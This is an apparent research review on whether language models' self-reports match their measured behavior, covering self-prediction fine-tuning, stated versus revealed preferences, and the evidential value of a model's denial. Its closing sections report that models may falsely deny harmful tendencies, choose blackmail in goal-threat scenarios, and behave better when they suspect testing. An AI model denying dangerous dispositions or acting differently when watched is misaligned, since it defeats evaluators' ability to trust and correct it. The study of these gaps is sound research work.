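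### Larger models and extra training

The larger models' self-reports were only 0.02 more accurate than the smaller models', though the confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.17) is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. The larger models did predict their own behavior better when they had reasoning switched on and could see the test items, but they improved just as much when asked about AI agents in general. They seem to understand better how AI assistants behave, but not which of those behaviors apply to them.

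A developer might instead try to teach a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured answers to yes-or-no questions. A typical training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "Yes" to. The researchers then tested the models on new kinds of question and scored how well each predicted its own tendency to favor "yes" regardless of topic, since this tendency differs a lot between models.

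All four models became better at predicting this tendency, but training also changed the tendency itself. The same weights produce a model's behavior and its description of that behavior, so training one can change the other. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions fit the old behavior in its training record (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85), so it had partly learned to describe its old behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say the same about Llama 3.3 70B, whose behavior changed the most, but their figures show the opposite (0.74 for the old behavior and 0.93 for the new). Gemma's behavior barely changed, so one round of training was nearly enough.

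Training can also improve a model's score without teaching it anything about itself. On the demographic bias test, the accuracy of Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41 after fine-tuning. But Gemma also began to behave more like other models, which makes any generic answer more accurate, and the accuracy of predicting Gemma's behavior from theirs rose by 0.12. The remaining gain of about 0.29 might be self-knowledge, but the gains did not extend consistently to other tests.

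Training a model to predict its own individual answers, as Binder and colleagues did, doesn't make its self-reports match its behavior across situations either. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training, Llama's accuracy on individual answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations only went from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that this is because no single computation contains the rate at which a model behaves a certain way across many situations.

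That can't be true of every tendency, since Plunkett and colleagues' models could report preferences that appeared only across many choices. Those preferences came from brief training on one narrow type of decision, which may have stored them in a compact form. A model's tendency to give in to users probably has no such single source.

### How far the result reaches

Models differ most in the airline tests, so those tests give a model the most to know about itself. They also provide the most limited evidence, because each model had only seven conditions and saw only the opening of what became a long conversation. The tests on academic subjects and exam points leave little model-specific behavior to report, because models find the same subjects hard and take the points in much the same subjects.

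The demographic bias test is more informative because it has 33 conditions and models vary a lot on it. A model's predictions from the exact items did add information beyond other models' behavior (a partial correlation of 0.15, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.26). But the model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its own behavior equally well. Perhaps reading the items leads a model to work out its own response, whoever the question is about. A preliminary analysis of two other tests, in which models saw the items and made predictions about a named model, supports this. On factual knowledge, the answers fit the answering model's behavior (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The model's own response would be privileged information of a sort, but the model doesn't present it as information about itself.

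The correlations also show only whether a model can predict in which situations it lies more, whereas a developer choosing between two models wants to know which of them lies more. Blandfort and Pawar also had to drop cases in which a model never misbehaved, because there was no variation to predict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never chose blackmail or any other harmful action in the scenarios that threatened their goals. If they had answered "I would never do that", the answer would have matched their measured behavior, but the scoring could not have counted it as accurate.

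### Preferences that predict advice but not effort

Other studies have found that what a model says it prefers can predict its behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and ranked the recipients from its answers. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to, and ranked the recipients again from this advice. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, even though they weren't told to act on their preferences (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

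The preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026) does report that, on such a task, how long models persist depends on who will receive the resulting donation.

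Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake.

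Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect a difference in effort, because adding a plea to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So an outcome can affect how well a model works even when nobody tells it to try less hard, but this effect came from a value that nearly all assistants share rather than from the model's own ranking.

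These results are consistent if a model's stated preferences predict its behavior better when the two measurements are more alike. "Which charity do you prefer?" and "Which charity should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so we would expect the answers to agree. Neither question is much like translating a Chinese text well. In 1977, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that people's attitudes also predict their behavior best when both concern the same action and target.

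Values inferred from past behavior also predict later behavior only partly. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) ranked what models value using the models' answers to tens of thousands of requests rather than their self-reports. For models with strong and regular preferences, such as Grok-4, the rankings predicted which of two values a model would favor in longer conversations. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values did not generally make the model less likely to refuse.

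### How the question changes the gap

The gap that studies report between stated and measured preferences often depends heavily on how the researchers asked. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between two at a time. They compared this ranking with one based on the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

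Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings, one from abstract questions and one from dilemmas, correlated at about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions. Forced answers give a nearly random preference the same weight as a firm one, so letting the model abstain removes much of the noise. But when models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give.

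Some reported gaps between a model's stated values and its choices may not be inconsistencies. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then gave them specific choices. One pair of questions asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then has the model play a man choosing between two women. The first question is about people in general, so a model could answer "no" and still choose the more attractive woman without contradicting itself. Another pair asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then has a self-driving car kill two people to save five. Someone could reasonably accept the first and reject the second. *Alignment Revisited* makes a stronger comparison when it asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes and then has the model choose "he" or "she" for a nurse and an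 engineer.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, found that 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but made the altruistic choice only 65.6% of the time. The first figure comes from the models' ratings of 15 statements on a seven-point scale, which averaged 5.65, or 77.5% of the way from 1 to 7. But a model that rates itself 5.65 out of 7 isn't predicting that it will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time, so the 12-point difference doesn't directly measure overconfidence.

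The choices are also an imperfect measure. Andric asked the models to advise a friend, which measures what they recommend to others. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the friend can swim out or wait for help. Advising the friend to wait counts as selfish, though it may simply be cautious. Models that described themselves as more altruistic did make somewhat more altruistic choices (a correlation of 0.36), but with only 24 models, this could be chance or a real, modest link.

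Questionnaires designed for people may also measure the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire about habits that matter in assistants, such as refusing too often or agreeing too readily. The models still described themselves consistently, but their descriptions did not match their behavior, except in how much they write.

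A model's choices can also differ from its preferences because it makes mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in three games that set a player's own payoff against the interests of others or the environment. The models acted more selfishly than their answers in separate preference tests suggested. Predictions of their behavior were more accurate when they accounted for both preferences and imperfect decision-making. A selfish choice could therefore mean that a model gives others' interests less weight than its answers suggest, or that it played the game badly.

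### Designs that could detect self-knowledge

A model's statements could match its behavior perfectly just because they are a generic description that fits many models. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies on both sides didn't compare a model's statements with predictions of its behavior made without consulting it. In the donation study, for example, another model's ranking might have predicted a model's advice almost as well as the model's own ranking did.

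Where models behave differently, researchers can check whether the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI assistants in general means anything. Suppose a model says that it gives in to users 10% of the time on law questions and that AI assistants do so 30% of the time. If its real rate is 15% and other models average 40%, the difference points in the right direction. Over many conditions, self-knowledge should produce a positive correlation between

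(answer about itself − answer about AI assistants) and (its own rate − other models' average rate).

Blandfort and Pawar calculated this for four versions of their questions. The correlations were between −0.03 and 0.05, none of them distinguishable from zero.

Researchers can also create the difference themselves by training an unusual preference into a model, as long as they check that its answer about other assistants hasn't changed too.

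### What a denial is worth

Suppose 20% of models would carry out some harmful act if they had the chance. When asked, 95% of those models deny it, and so do all the models that wouldn't do it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model would do it after denying it is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.19 / 0.99 ≈ 19.2%

The denial lowers the probability that the model is dangerous by less than one percentage point, even though 81% of denials are true. An admission would prove the model dangerous, because only dangerous models admit anything in this example. Real admissions are less reliable. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact items from the lying test, the models overestimated how often they would lie by 15 points on average.

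The value of a denial depends on how often dangerous models falsely deny being dangerous. If only half of them did, a denial would lower the probability that a model is dangerous to 11.1%, and if one in ten did, to 2.4%. Developers have to measure that rate in other models, because they can't learn it by asking a model whether it is honest. They can put the question to models whose behavior they have already measured, or to models they have trained to misbehave, and count the false denials. The resulting rate may not hold for a model that has learned to misbehave in some other way.

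A model's stated value deserves more weight when it concerns a specific situation and the model has been given the material it would work with. Developers should also ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general. If the answers match, they have learned nothing specific to that model. If only the answer about itself is reassuring, the reason may be the model's tendency to describe itself favorably. When developers can't test the model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using its answer to the general question or the measured behavior of a similar model.

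If a model's reports are grounded, so that changing whatever drives its behavior also changes what it reports, a dangerous model is less likely to give the same denial as a safe one. So far, Atkinson and colleagues have shown such a link only for groups of models with simple trained preferences.

Measured behavior is better evidence than a model's denial, but it may not carry over to slightly different situations. When Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their tests, a model's behavior in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with its behavior in the originals. The exception was scenarios involving blackmail and similar acts, where the correlation was 0.56.

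Another weakness is that recent models often suspect they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found this suspicion in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Blandfort and Pawar say their controls can't detect it. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 might therefore have perfect records in the blackmail scenarios because they have good values or because they recognized the test.

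Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those without ever flagging a safe one. A model that passes then has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognize it and behave well, the test catches only 40%, and a model that passes has a 13% chance of being dangerous. A passing model's denial that it is dangerous may add little evidence, because a model that can recognize a test of its behavior can probably also tell when a question about its values is part of a test.
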